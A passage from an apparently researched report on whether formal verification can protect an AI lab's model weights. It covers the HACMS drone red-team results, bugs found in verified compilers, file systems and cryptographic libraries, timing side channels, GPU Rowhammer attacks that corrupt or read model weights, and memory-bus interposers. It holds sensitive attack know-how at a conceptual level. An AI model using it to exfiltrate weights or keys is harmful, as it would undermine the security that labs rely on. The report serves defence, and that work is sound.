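| Camera software and its Linux | None, and the developers expected flaws | Send false camera data, which the mission software checks |

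The first two columns come from the developers' descriptions, and the third partly follows from the design. Boeing needed VxWorks, which is unverified, because of the flight computer's hardware. The team accepted this because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer.

Even seL4's proofs were incomplete for some versions of the kernel. The developers' article, published after the programme ended, lists the full set of theorems for 32-bit Arm, but only functional correctness for the Arm version that hosts virtual machines. The quadcopter had an Arm processor and ran Linux in a virtual machine, so the integrity and confidentiality theorems probably did not apply to the kernel the red team attacked. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept it, the helicopter's kernel had no proof at all, because the developers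 announced their first x86 proof only in 2018. The kernel withstood the attacks anyway, which is some evidence of good design and careful development, but not a test of the theorems.

The developers also used a tool called AGREE to prove properties of the whole design. Each component has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. AGREE checks whether the contract for the whole system follows from the contracts of its parts, and if it doesn't, produces an example in which the system's contract is broken. The developers used it to check the rules for sharing control of the helicopter among several ground stations. A station might be allowed to move the camera but not to change the route, and the helicopter must ignore any command the station isn't allowed to give.

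A result like this depends on the components satisfying their contracts, which the developers had to establish separately, sometimes only by testing. Another tool turned the verified design into a working system by generating the configuration and the code that connects the components, but most of that tool was unverified. The seL4 team acknowledges that the last step, from these pieces to a claim about the aircraft's security, was an informal argument.

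Dividing the software into partitions probably helped most. For a demonstration in 2017, the team also flew an insecure version of its quadcopter, in which the encryption was not isolated from the camera software. The attackers came in over Wi-Fi, used a memory error in the camera software to reach the encryption keys, replaced the keys with their own, and took control from their own ground station. In the secure version, the keys belonged to a small encryption component in its own partition. Linux could send that component messages but could not read or write its memory. The security of the flight commands then depended mainly on the kernel keeping the partitions apart and on the encryption component working correctly.

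Boeing's engineers first moved all the existing mission software into a single virtual machine on seL4. The seL4 team points out that this step alone adds no security, because everything an attacker might want is still in the same place. The engineers then split the software into several virtual machines with narrow connections between them, and finally rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4. An AI lab that only moved its existing servers onto a verified hypervisor would likewise gain almost no security.

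### The red team's own verdict

The attackers described the results more cautiously than DARPA did. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. DARPA writes that nobody has hacked the system to this day.

Both statements can be true, because a vulnerability doesn't always let an attacker take control. Some of the flaws that the red team found at the start were also outside the programme's objectives, so the defenders concentrated on the others. Cofer and colleagues quote from the final assessment by the red team, who found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components. This result is impressive because the methods were supposed to exclude exactly these kinds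 of error. In the same assessment, the red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", which is a more modest claim than DARPA's.

Draper Laboratory mentions one flaw that memory safety would not have prevented. The red team found a replay attack by hand, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. A repeated message can be well-formed and carry valid authentication, so a theorem that the quadcopter accepts only such messages does not rule out the attack. The red team later showed that its model checker could find the same attack automatically in a model extracted from the C code. Formal methods could therefore have caught the problem, but only once someone thought to check for repeated messages.

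*Assessment Foundations for DARPA's CASE* (Sutton, 2018), a set of slides for a later DARPA programme, recommends that attackers look for this kind of omission. Sutton, who managed security research at Sandia National Laboratories, suggested that a red team ask whether the developers verified the right properties and whether their model matches the real machine. Sutton also suggested that the team try to prove properties the developers left out, because a failed proof may reveal a way in. The HACMS red team began attempting such proofs, but its most complete one was for a program that makes two lights blink.

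The attackers and defenders also worked together closely. After each phase, the red team gave its findings to the defenders, who used them in the next version. This is a sensible way to build a secure system, but it makes it harder to tell how much verification contributed. The final vehicles had been through several rounds of attack and repair by people who knew each other's methods, and unverified software would also have improved in those rounds.

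AI labs also have to fear attackers with more time than the HACMS team's six weeks. On RAND's scale, even an SL3 attacker may have several months. The HACMS team did start with the source code and, in the second phase, root access, which an outsider might have needed months to get. But the test is still weak evidence of what a state could do with years of work and the freedom to attack the hardware, the suppliers and the staff.

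### Valid commands

The defenders made another assumption that a lab can't safely make. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a military operator may do. They wrote that there would be no straightforward defence if an attacker took over that user's identity.

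*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor et al., 2025) examines what attackers can do with commands the system accepts. Its examples come from two widely used drone autopilots, not from the HACMS software. In ArduPilot, an attacker who can send commands can open the parachute while the drone is climbing. The documentation forbids this, but the software doesn't check. In PX4, a command can raise the maximum pitch rate, the speed at which the drone tilts forwards or backwards, to 1,800 degrees per second. With some other settings turned up high, 221 degrees per second was enough to crash the drone. The messages in these attacks are well-formed and authenticated, so a proof that a drone accepts only such messages would not rule the attacks out.

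A program that checks each command against a set of safety rules can stop these attacks. But an attacker who controls the drone's network software could send commands that bypass the checker. Amorim and colleagues therefore put the checker and the flight software in one partition on seL4 and the network software in another, so that every command has to pass the check. They have built this system for simulated drones.

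A lab's byte-counting gateway relies on the same combination of isolation and a rule that limits valid requests. HACMS tested the isolation thoroughly but barely tested such rules, which a lab would depend on whenever someone stole a researcher's login.

### Tests since HACMS

In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Nobody succeeded, according to Raymond Richards, who managed the programme and was quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Attackers could do what they liked with the camera software, including crashing the virtual machine it ran in, but they could not get from there to the flight controls. An operator on the ground could restart the virtual machine.

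This adds little to the earlier results. The magazine didn't report how many people tried or how long they spent, and convention visitors have less reason to persist than a paid team with six weeks. DARPA had also disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, as the safety rules required. The programme's code has been public for years, and nobody is known to have hacked the rebuilt quadcopter. But few people have had much reason to try, because its autopilot never came into wide use.

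DARPA's current programme, PROVERS, is meant to let developers use formal methods without expert training. DARPA (2023) planned it to last 42 months and gave it its own red team, plus a separate research centre to measure the results. One team, led by Collins Aerospace, is developing a set of tools called INSPECTA and applying them to software that lets several drones carry out a mission together.

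*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes the team's first integration, reported in September 2025. The Collins software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission with several simulated drones. The software needs more than one processor core to run fast enough, and seL4's multicore support wasn't ready, so the engineers ran one part of it on seL4 and left two other applications in the simulation. The demonstration showed that the software still worked, but it did not involve an attack. All of the Collins software on the board was in one virtual machine, so the design was still close to Boeing's first step. The team planned to add verified protections such as a firewall and a component that monitors the software's behaviour.

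In a July 2026 abstract for *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, a verification workshop at CAV, Cofer described the work as still in progress. No red-team result from PROVERS appears to be public.

The programme has meanwhile produced some useful components. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois presented a verified network card driver, made with a tool that matured during PROVERS. A lab's gateway would need a driver like this. The proof depends on a model of the card that the engineers built from its datasheet, and another speaker at the summit warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete.

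Better evidence may come from the US Air Force. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June that the Air Force would apply formal methods to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone already in service. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that each project in this series will take about 24 months, so the Reaper work should end around the middle of 2027. DARPA is also offering to pay for red-team tests before and after developers add formal methods to an existing system. If the developers change little else, such tests could measure what verification contributes, which HACMS could not do.

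None of these programmes has reported a red-team test in a cloud or an AI data centre, where verified kernels are still rare. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney told the 2026 summit that the use of seL4 in large server environments "remains underexplored", and presented a prototype for running many small, changing services on it, with early results on speed. A lab could adapt the second phase of HACMS without waiting for such a system, because a gateway needs only one core. The lab could give a red team root access to the Linux servers behind a verified gateway, put a dummy file the size of a model's weights on them, and measure how much of it the team could get out.

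## How have verified programs failed through wrong specifications and unverified code?

The HACMS attackers had only six weeks for each test. Other researchers have tested verified programs for months or years and found bugs. Almost all of these were in the specification or in unverified code that the proved part depended on.

### Unverified code around the proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it along with ten unverified compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. Several compilers compile each program, and a script runs the compiled versions and compares their output. If one version's output differs from the others, its compiler probably miscompiled the program. This works only if every program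 has a single correct result, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested had silently produced wrong code for some valid program, including CompCert, which is partly verified. One function checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the code CompCert generated returned false. If a compiler wrongly treats −1 as a 32-bit number without a sign, it becomes 4,294,967,295. This error and five others were in the unverified front end, which interprets the source text before the verified part takes over. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions between number types.

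CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor was also incomplete. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold anything below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The developer had relied on the assembler, which processes the compiler's output, to reject such numbers, and it did.

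Yang and colleagues ran tests for the equivalent of six years on one processor and found no errors that led to wrong results in the proved middle part of CompCert, which optimises the code. Later tests with Csmith caused CompCert's back end to stop with an internal error in some cases, according to a developer's comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These failures inconvenience users but do not produce wrong code.

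A lab that wanted several gateways to share one byte allowance would need a distributed system, a program whose copies on different servers have to agree on the data even when some of them crash. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

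Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its unverified shim layer sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A single lost packet could leave a server permanently out of date. In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a data item. The server then ran both commands, and later requests got the wrong answers. The verified code handled each command correctly, but the shim layer had wrongly passed it part of the name as a command.

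The code that reads messages for a lab's gateway could fail in the same way. Suppose it takes *len* from a field that the sender fills in, while the network card transmits the whole message. The proof that sent ≤ B would still be valid for the lengths the gateway received, but those lengths could be wrong.

FSCQ is a file system with a proof that it keeps saved data through a crash. In 2018 researchers tested it with CrashMonkey, a tool that simulates crashes after short sequences of file operations. They ran 300 tests, each with a single operation, and in one of them FSCQ lost data that a program had explicitly told it to write to disk. An optimisation in the unverified code that connected FSCQ's main program to C had broken the property that the developers had proved. Another team's tool later found three new bugs in FSCQ and a second verified file system, Yxv6.

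### Specifications that left something out

When a client gets no reply from a server, it usually resends its request. The server has to recognise the duplicate, or a customer might pay twice. IronFleet's code recognised duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this feature off, and the code still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include handling each request exactly once. They added a code comment saying so. Even if their definition was right, a user who expected this guarantee didn't have it.

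Negative testing, which means breaking a program on purpose to see whether its proof fails, would suit a lab's gateway well. For example, an engineer could delete the instruction that saves the gateway's byte counter to disk. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would allow a counter that resets on a reboot.

A counter that restarted from zero also let an attack called KRACK, published in 2017, break Wi-Fi encryption. In WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks at the time, a device and a router agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, called the handshake. When the third message arrives, the device installs the key and starts numbering the packets it encrypts. It must never use the same number twice with one key. But if the router receives no confirmation, it resends the third message, and the device installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.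 An attacker between the two can cause this by blocking the confirmation.

The repeated numbers matter because of how the encryption works. The device uses the key and the packet number to compute a string of bits, the keystream K, and combines it with the message P:

C = P ⊕ K

Here C is the encrypted packet, and ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. If two packets have the same number, they also have the same keystream. An attacker who knows or guesses the first message can compute the keystream and use it to read the second:

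K = C₁ ⊕ P₁

P₂ = C₂ ⊕ K

Researchers had published a security proof for the handshake in 2005. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) says the proof appears correct, because the handshake produces a secret key even when an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure if the numbers never repeat. But nobody had proved the combination secure, as Vanhoef (2017), one of the attack's two discoverers, pointed out in a talk. The handshake proof did not cover when a device installs the key.

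The attack was even worse on many Linux and Android devices. Their software erased the key from memory after first installing it, apparently because of a remark in the Wi-Fi standard, so the second installation used an all-zero key.

The 2005 work on WPA2 was not a machine-checked proof about code, although KRACK is often described as a failure of formal verification. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) calls it "proof sketches" of the protocol's core. A proof checker would not have caught the flaw, because the flaw lay in what the proof left out.

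Formal methods helped with the repair. The discoverers of the KRACK attacks had argued only informally that their first countermeasures would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the discoverers bypassed both their own countermeasures and IEEE's. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that combined the handshake, key renewal, sleep mode and encryption, and that let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Their prover found the KRACK attacks in the model without countermeasures, and proved that some of the later countermeasures prevent those attacks and many others. The proof covers only the design, so a particular phone could still implement it wrongly.

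A more recent theorem concerns zlib, a widely used compression library. According to a presentation by the developers of Lean, an AI system converted zlib to Lean, the proof language, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original:

decompress(compress(d)) = d

The theorem holds for any data *d* no larger than the permitted output size. The property is useful, but a "compressor" that just copies its input would satisfy it too, as long as the decompressor also copied. The theorem can't guarantee that the output is any smaller, or that other programs can read it. The evidence for compatibility is that the converted program passed zlib's test suite. The theorem also covers only files that this compressor produced, so if a lab used the program to unpack data from the internet, an attacker could send it files outside the theorem's scope that no compressor had produced.

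### The dispute over libcrux

A lab that encrypts its weights also depends on a cryptographic library. One such library, Cryspen's libcrux, includes partly verified versions of two new standard algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. GitLab's security notice *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (December 2025) describes a bug on Arm processors that lack a particular instruction. The unverified code that replaced this instruction passed on the wrong arguments, producing incorrect shared keys and invalid signatures.

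In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen's co-founder, Bhargavan (2026), replied a week later on the company's website. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He said he had introduced the Arm bug himself, in code his test machines never ran, and that another bug was in an unverified wrapper.

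Symbolic Software disputed this the same day. According to its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the specification of ML-KEM had been wrong since August 2024. A proof would have exposed the error, but the developers had marked it "admitted", which, like "sorry" in Isabelle, makes the tool accept a statement without proof. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later listed thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

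One of the four concerned AVX2, a set of fast instructions on Intel processors. The developers couldn't prove how the processor behaves, so they wrote down assumptions about it, and their assumption about multiplication was false. A false assumption is worse than a gap in the proof because it can be used to prove anything. A proof checker given 0 = 1 as an assumption will accept a correct derivation that any two numbers are equal.

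Both sides could be largely right, because Bhargavan was writing about verified code while these four errors were in specifications and proofs. Code can work correctly even if its specification is wrong, but then the proof is not the reason to trust it. Bhargavan had also said that not all of libcrux was verified yet and that the documentation listed what had been proved. Kobeissi mainly complained that Cryspen did not make clear to users what had and had not been verified.

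The complaint seems fair, at least in part. Bhargavan said in his reply that Cryspen was revising its documentation to be more precise. In March the company fixed two ML-DSA bugs and credited the person who reported them, according to an update from Symbolic Software (2026). In one of them, libcrux's check on the size of the numbers in a signature, which the standard requires, had no effect. Bhargavan also told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". The remark is quoted in *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi.

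Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed considerably in how they documented what was proved and in whether they automatically reran the proofs when the code changed. Before relying on any verified library, a lab should get a list of every assumed or admitted statement and have someone other than the developers review it.

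### Errors in the tools

Three of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in verification tools. IronFleet came with a prover that crashed at once because it combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The script that managed the verification stopped reading the output before the crash message, so it reported success and would have approved any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. In another case, interrupting the verification produced a message that there were no errors. The developers fixed all three bugs. The simplest protection is to periodically give the tools a false statement, on the same machines that check the real proofs, and check that the tools reject it.

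Tools that translate code for the prover can cause subtler errors. Cryspen's tool Hax translates Rust into F*, the language in which the developers write the proofs. If the translation changes what a program does, the proof holds for the F* version but not necessarily for the Rust code that runs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) argues that Hax has structural gaps, and Bhargavan accepts that users have to trust the tool. On some processors, the seL4 developers avoid a similar problem with their C compiler by checking the compiled binary.

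The core of a proof checker could also be wrong. Fonseca and colleagues traced the serious tool bugs to code around the core, but they did not set out to test the core, so their findings give little evidence about its reliability. For Lean, programmers have written several independent versions of the core in different languages, and a public website compares them. If one version accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

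Csmith finds compiler bugs by the same principle, and Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. But they also mention an older experiment in which programmers working independently made many of the same mistakes. Versions of Lean's core might have more in common than compilers do, because they all have to implement the same logic. No matter how many versions there are, they will all accept a valid proof of the wrong specification.

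### Do verified programs have fewer bugs?

Three of these studies also counted bugs in unverified programs, so they allow a rough comparison. The compiler and file-system researchers tested those programs themselves, while Fonseca and colleagues took a sample of bugs that users and developers had already reported:

| Type of code | Bugs found in the proved part | Bugs found in similar unverified code | Main weakness of the comparison |
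|---|---|---|---|
| Middle stages of C compilers | None in CompCert | 49 in GCC, 75 in LLVM | CompCert optimises less and supports less of C |
| Protocols of distributed systems | None in three systems | 12 in four systems | Research prototypes against large products with many users |
| File systems after a crash | None in FSCQ, but one in its unverified code | 8 in btrfs, 2 in F2FS, none in ext4 or xfs | FSCQ had only the 300 shortest tests |

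The compiler result is the strongest evidence for verification, because Yang and colleagues had tuned Csmith to find errors in exactly the part of CompCert that its developer had proved correct. The file system results are weaker evidence. CrashMonkey found no new bugs in ext4 and xfs, two unverified systems that had been in use for many years, even though it ran hundreds of thousands more tests on them than on FSCQ.

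Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs in verified and unverified distributed systems. The benefit of verification also depends heavily on choosing the right part to verify. Only 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled from the unverified products, about 2%, were protocol errors. Most of the others were in storage and management tools, so a perfect proof of the protocol would have left nearly all the bugs in place.

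Jones (2017), a sceptic on a system-safety mailing list, argued in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that a fair comparison would give other methods the same resources as verification. A team that spent as many years on testing and review as a verification team spends on proofs might also produce very reliable software. None of these studies made that comparison.

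HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to build, provides the longest record of a verified library in everyday use. Firefox and Linux use code from it. The developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan reports that in nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C, which is just over 1% of the total. He is describing his own project, but his account fits what outside researchers found in CompCert and the distributed systems.

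Verification can also expose bugs in other people's code. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* explains that Cryspen, while verifying libcrux's version of ML-KEM, found a division whose running time depended on secret data. Widely used unverified implementations had the same flaw, now called KyberSlash.

The proofs in these cases mostly kept out the errors they were meant to exclude, so the failures don't discredit verification. The remaining errors were concentrated in specifications and a small amount of connecting code. That helps defenders, who can test a few hundred or a few thousand lines much more thoroughly than a whole system. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at such places, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. But attackers can read the same research and will look there first, and a single error in the code that passes message lengths to a gateway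 could let the weights out.

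## Can hardware defeat software that has been proved correct?

Even if a lab has tested all the unverified code around its gateway and found no more errors, the proof that sent ≤ B still assumes that the processor behaves like the model in the proof. Real chips do things that the model leaves out, such as taking longer over some operations than others. Occasionally they also do things that the model rules out, as when a memory chip returns a different number from the one a program stored. Researchers have built attacks that exploit both kinds of behavior, some with equipment that costs less than a laptop.

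### Leaks through timing

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that it can read much faster than main memory. If two programs take turns on one processor core, each pushes some of the other's data out of the cache. A program can time its own reads to find out which of its data is gone, and so learn something about what the other was doing. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, distinguish side channels, in which the victim leaks information by accident, from covert channels, in which a malicious program on the inside deliberately sends signals.

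Covert channels used to seem less dangerous because they need that inside help. Spectre, an attack published in 2018, gets it from correct programs. When a processor reaches a condition it can't yet evaluate, it guesses the outcome and works ahead. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in the cache. An attacker who can influence the guesses can make a bug-free program read a secret during this discarded work, then recover the secret from the traces. Every result the program keeps is still correct, so its proof remains true.

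seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover such leaks, because a real machine also has hidden state in its caches and in the circuits that make the guesses. Write *s* for the state that the theorem describes and *c* for the hidden state. The time a step takes depends on both:

duration = f(s, c)

A secret can change *c* without changing anything in *s* that the observer may read. If two machines hold different weights, the parts of *s* that the observer may read are then the same on both, as the theorem guarantees, but one machine runs more slowly.

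These leaks threaten a lab's encryption keys more than the weights. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. Some cache channels are much faster, but they carry data only to another program on the same hardware, and a thief would still have to get the whole file past the gateway. A key is small enough to fit within almost any limit on outgoing data, and it can decrypt every copy of the weights encrypted with it, including any backup or checkpoint that the gateway doesn't guard.

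### Time protection

Ge and colleagues argued that operating systems should prevent timing leaks, just as they prevent programs from reading each other's memory. Under their scheme, called time protection, the operating system must divide or reset all hidden state that two domains share.

The small caches inside a core are hard to divide, so the kernel flushes them (resets them to a fixed state) whenever it switches domains. Flushing wouldn't work for the large caches that several cores share, because a program on another core can watch them at the same time. The kernel divides these caches by controlling which pages of memory each domain gets. A page's address determines where in the cache its data can go, and pages fall into groups, called colours, that never compete for the same space. The number of colours is

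S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in which it can store the data from a given address, and P is the size of a page. A cache of 1,048,576 bytes with 16 such places and pages of 4,096 bytes has 16 colours, so two domains could have eight each.

The kernel's own code and data also leave traces, so each domain gets its own copy of the kernel. The flush can also leak information, because it takes longer when the previous domain has changed a lot of data. The kernel therefore always waits as long as the slowest possible flush would take. After the switch, the next domain's speed depends only on its own data, its own share of the large caches and the fixed state of the small ones, none of which contains information about another domain's secrets.

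Ge and colleagues built a version of seL4 that works like this and tested it on Arm and x86 processors. It slowed the system only slightly and removed most of the leaks. The rest remained because the processors had no instruction for resetting some of their hidden state. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray concluded that time protection could be proved only on hardware with stronger guarantees than today's instruction sets provide.

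Engineers have since built such hardware by adding an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction resets all the hidden state in a core and always takes at least a set time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) reports that fence.t needs 0.4% more silicon, is no slower than flushing the data cache, and closed every known timing channel on that processor.

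A proof also has to deal with the fact that nobody knows the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory. Buckley and colleagues replaced this unknown sequence with a set of touched addresses, which contains every address the kernel might use while it serves a domain. They then require that

addresses used ⊆ touched addresses ⊆ the domain's own partition

If this holds, the order of the accesses doesn't matter, because none of them can affect another domain's share of the cache. The resulting theorem is that any kernel that correctly tracks the addresses it touches provides time protection on hardware that meets a precise list of requirements. In 2023 the researchers had not yet connected this theorem to seL4's existing proofs, which would have to change in many places.

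The attempt still exposed a flaw in the earlier method. Ge and colleagues had tried to hide the traces of some shared kernel data by loading all of it into the cache at every switch, but Buckley and colleagues found while formalising this step that it doesn't put the cache into a known state. They also measured one of the leaks that time protection is supposed to remove. When two domains shared a kernel, each signal carried about 0.01 bits of information from one to the other. With separate kernels, the researchers could not distinguish the leak from measurement noise.

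In their theorem, Buckley and colleagues assume a single core and domains that never communicate. A gateway has to receive messages, and even a one-way message can leak information to the sender, because the time the kernel takes to deliver it may depend on what the recipient has been doing. They left this problem for later work.

A lab can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the gateway its own processor and running nothing else on it, so that no other program can time the gateway's cache. A hijacked server behind the gateway could still signal to the outside through the timing of its messages, and Ge and colleagues consider such channels impossible to prevent once a program can talk to the outside world. But the byte limit restricts how much the server can leak this way. Suppose the server can choose among 1,024 moments for each message, which adds 10 bits, and each message uses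 at least 64 bytes of the limit. A limit of four billion bytes then allows at most 62.5 million messages, and their timing can carry about 78 million extra bytes, or 2% of the limit. This works only if the gateway counts message headers as well as contents, because otherwise the attacker could send any number of empty messages.

### Flipped bits

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of bits many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip before the next refresh. The program never writes to those neighbouring rows, so it doesn't need permission to write to them. seL4's integrity theorem guarantees that a component can't change data it has no permission to change. That guarantee then fails on the real machine because the memory doesn't behave as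 the proof assumes.

One flipped bit could defeat the gateway. Suppose its counter stands at 3,999,999,000, with 1,000 bytes left. If the counter's top bit flips from 1 to 0, the count drops by 2,147,483,648, and the attacker can send more than two billion extra bytes. The gateway could protect itself by keeping three copies of the counter and using the value that at least two of them share. The extra copies would make no difference on an ideal processor, so to show that they help, engineers would have to prove the rule for a model of the machine in which any one copy can change at any moment.

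Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory are more than ten years old. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first one on the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 workstation card. The attack produced only eight bit flips in the part of the memory tested, but these were enough to ruin five image-recognition models. A single flip cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories.

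A single bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. In the 16-bit format that these models used, a typical weight has the value

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where *e* and *m* are whole numbers. The top bit of *e* is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything else in the calculation. Flips in *m* barely matter, and one of them reduced ResNet50's accuracy only to 80.24%. The researchers couldn't choose which bit would flip, so they kept moving the model's data until a vulnerable bit held an important part of a weight. Eight attempts were usually enough.

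An attacker can also use the flips to take control of the machine. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targeted the card's page tables, which record which memory each program may use. A flip in the attacker's own page table made it point to another page table, which the attacker could then rewrite. This gave an ordinary program access to all the memory on the card. The researchers used it to read a language model's weights and steal encryption keys. They also changed one instruction in a widely used Nvidia library, which cut models' accuracy, in the worst case to zero, without changing the weights.

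The GPUBreach attack then spread from the card to the host computer, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU correctly kept the card out of most of the host's memory, but the card must be able to write to some of its driver's data there, and the driver trusted this data. The attackers corrupted it, which caused the driver to damage the Linux kernel and gave them root access. Formal verification could prevent this last step if the driver's specification treated everything the card writes as possibly hostile.

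### Error-correcting memory

Both attacks relied on error correction being off. Workstation cards often have it off because it takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. GPUBreach found it off by default at two cloud providers. Nvidia's main advice against Rowhammer was to turn error correction on.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each small block of data, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the original is the only valid pattern one bit away, and the hardware restores it. If two bits flip, the hardware detects and reports an error but can't correct it, because it can't determine which valid pattern was the original. Three flips can bring the block within one bit of a different valid pattern. The hardware then flips that fourth bit, as it would to correct a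 single error, and the program receives wrong data without warning.

Until 2026, attacks on graphics cards caused too few bit flips for two or three to occur in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that caused up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer. With error correction off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card. The attack produced two flips in 387 blocks and three flips in two blocks.

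With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The researchers also found one silent error of three bit flips, which let them gain root access to the host even with the IOMMU on. They needed four days to find suitable bits, but then less than two minutes to get control of the card's memory. The card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a two-flip error, so they could exploit those errors too, but only with the IOMMU off.

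Nvidia now recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU, according to an August summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The GPUThor results suggest that it limits the takeover but does not block it entirely. Nvidia also advises administrators to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors, but the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

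Frontier labs mostly train on data-centre accelerators, which use a different type of memory called HBM. The GPUThor team found no bit flips on the one HBM card it tested, or on several newer workstation and gaming cards. Nvidia also saw none on HBM2e cards under the same attack patterns, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. These results are reassuring but don't show that HBM is immune, because attackers may not have found the right pattern yet. The GPUHammer paper notes that tests with special equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips, and many data-centre cards rely on the same class of error correction that GPUThor broke.

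All these attacks require running programs on the card. An intruder with an ordinary account on a training machine might be able to do that, but a customer who only sends prompts to a model can't. A dedicated gateway is harder to attack this way because it runs none of the attacker's code. However, researchers have flipped bits over a network through network cards that let remote computers access memory directly, so a gateway shouldn't have such a card.

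### Taps on the memory bus

An attacker who can open the server can also target its memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to protected areas of main memory. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection, each using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

Battering RAM and WireTap are attacks that work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and KU Leuven says its device cost less than 50 euros. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's SGX system (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of the equipment for the two attacks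 at $50 to $1,000.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) later extended WireTap to current servers with DDR5 memory. Its set-up cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts and could be built with only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier study had needed equipment worth about $170,000.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Processors affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel and AMD server processors | Read protected data by tampering with memory traffic |
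| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Extracted keys by watching memory traffic |
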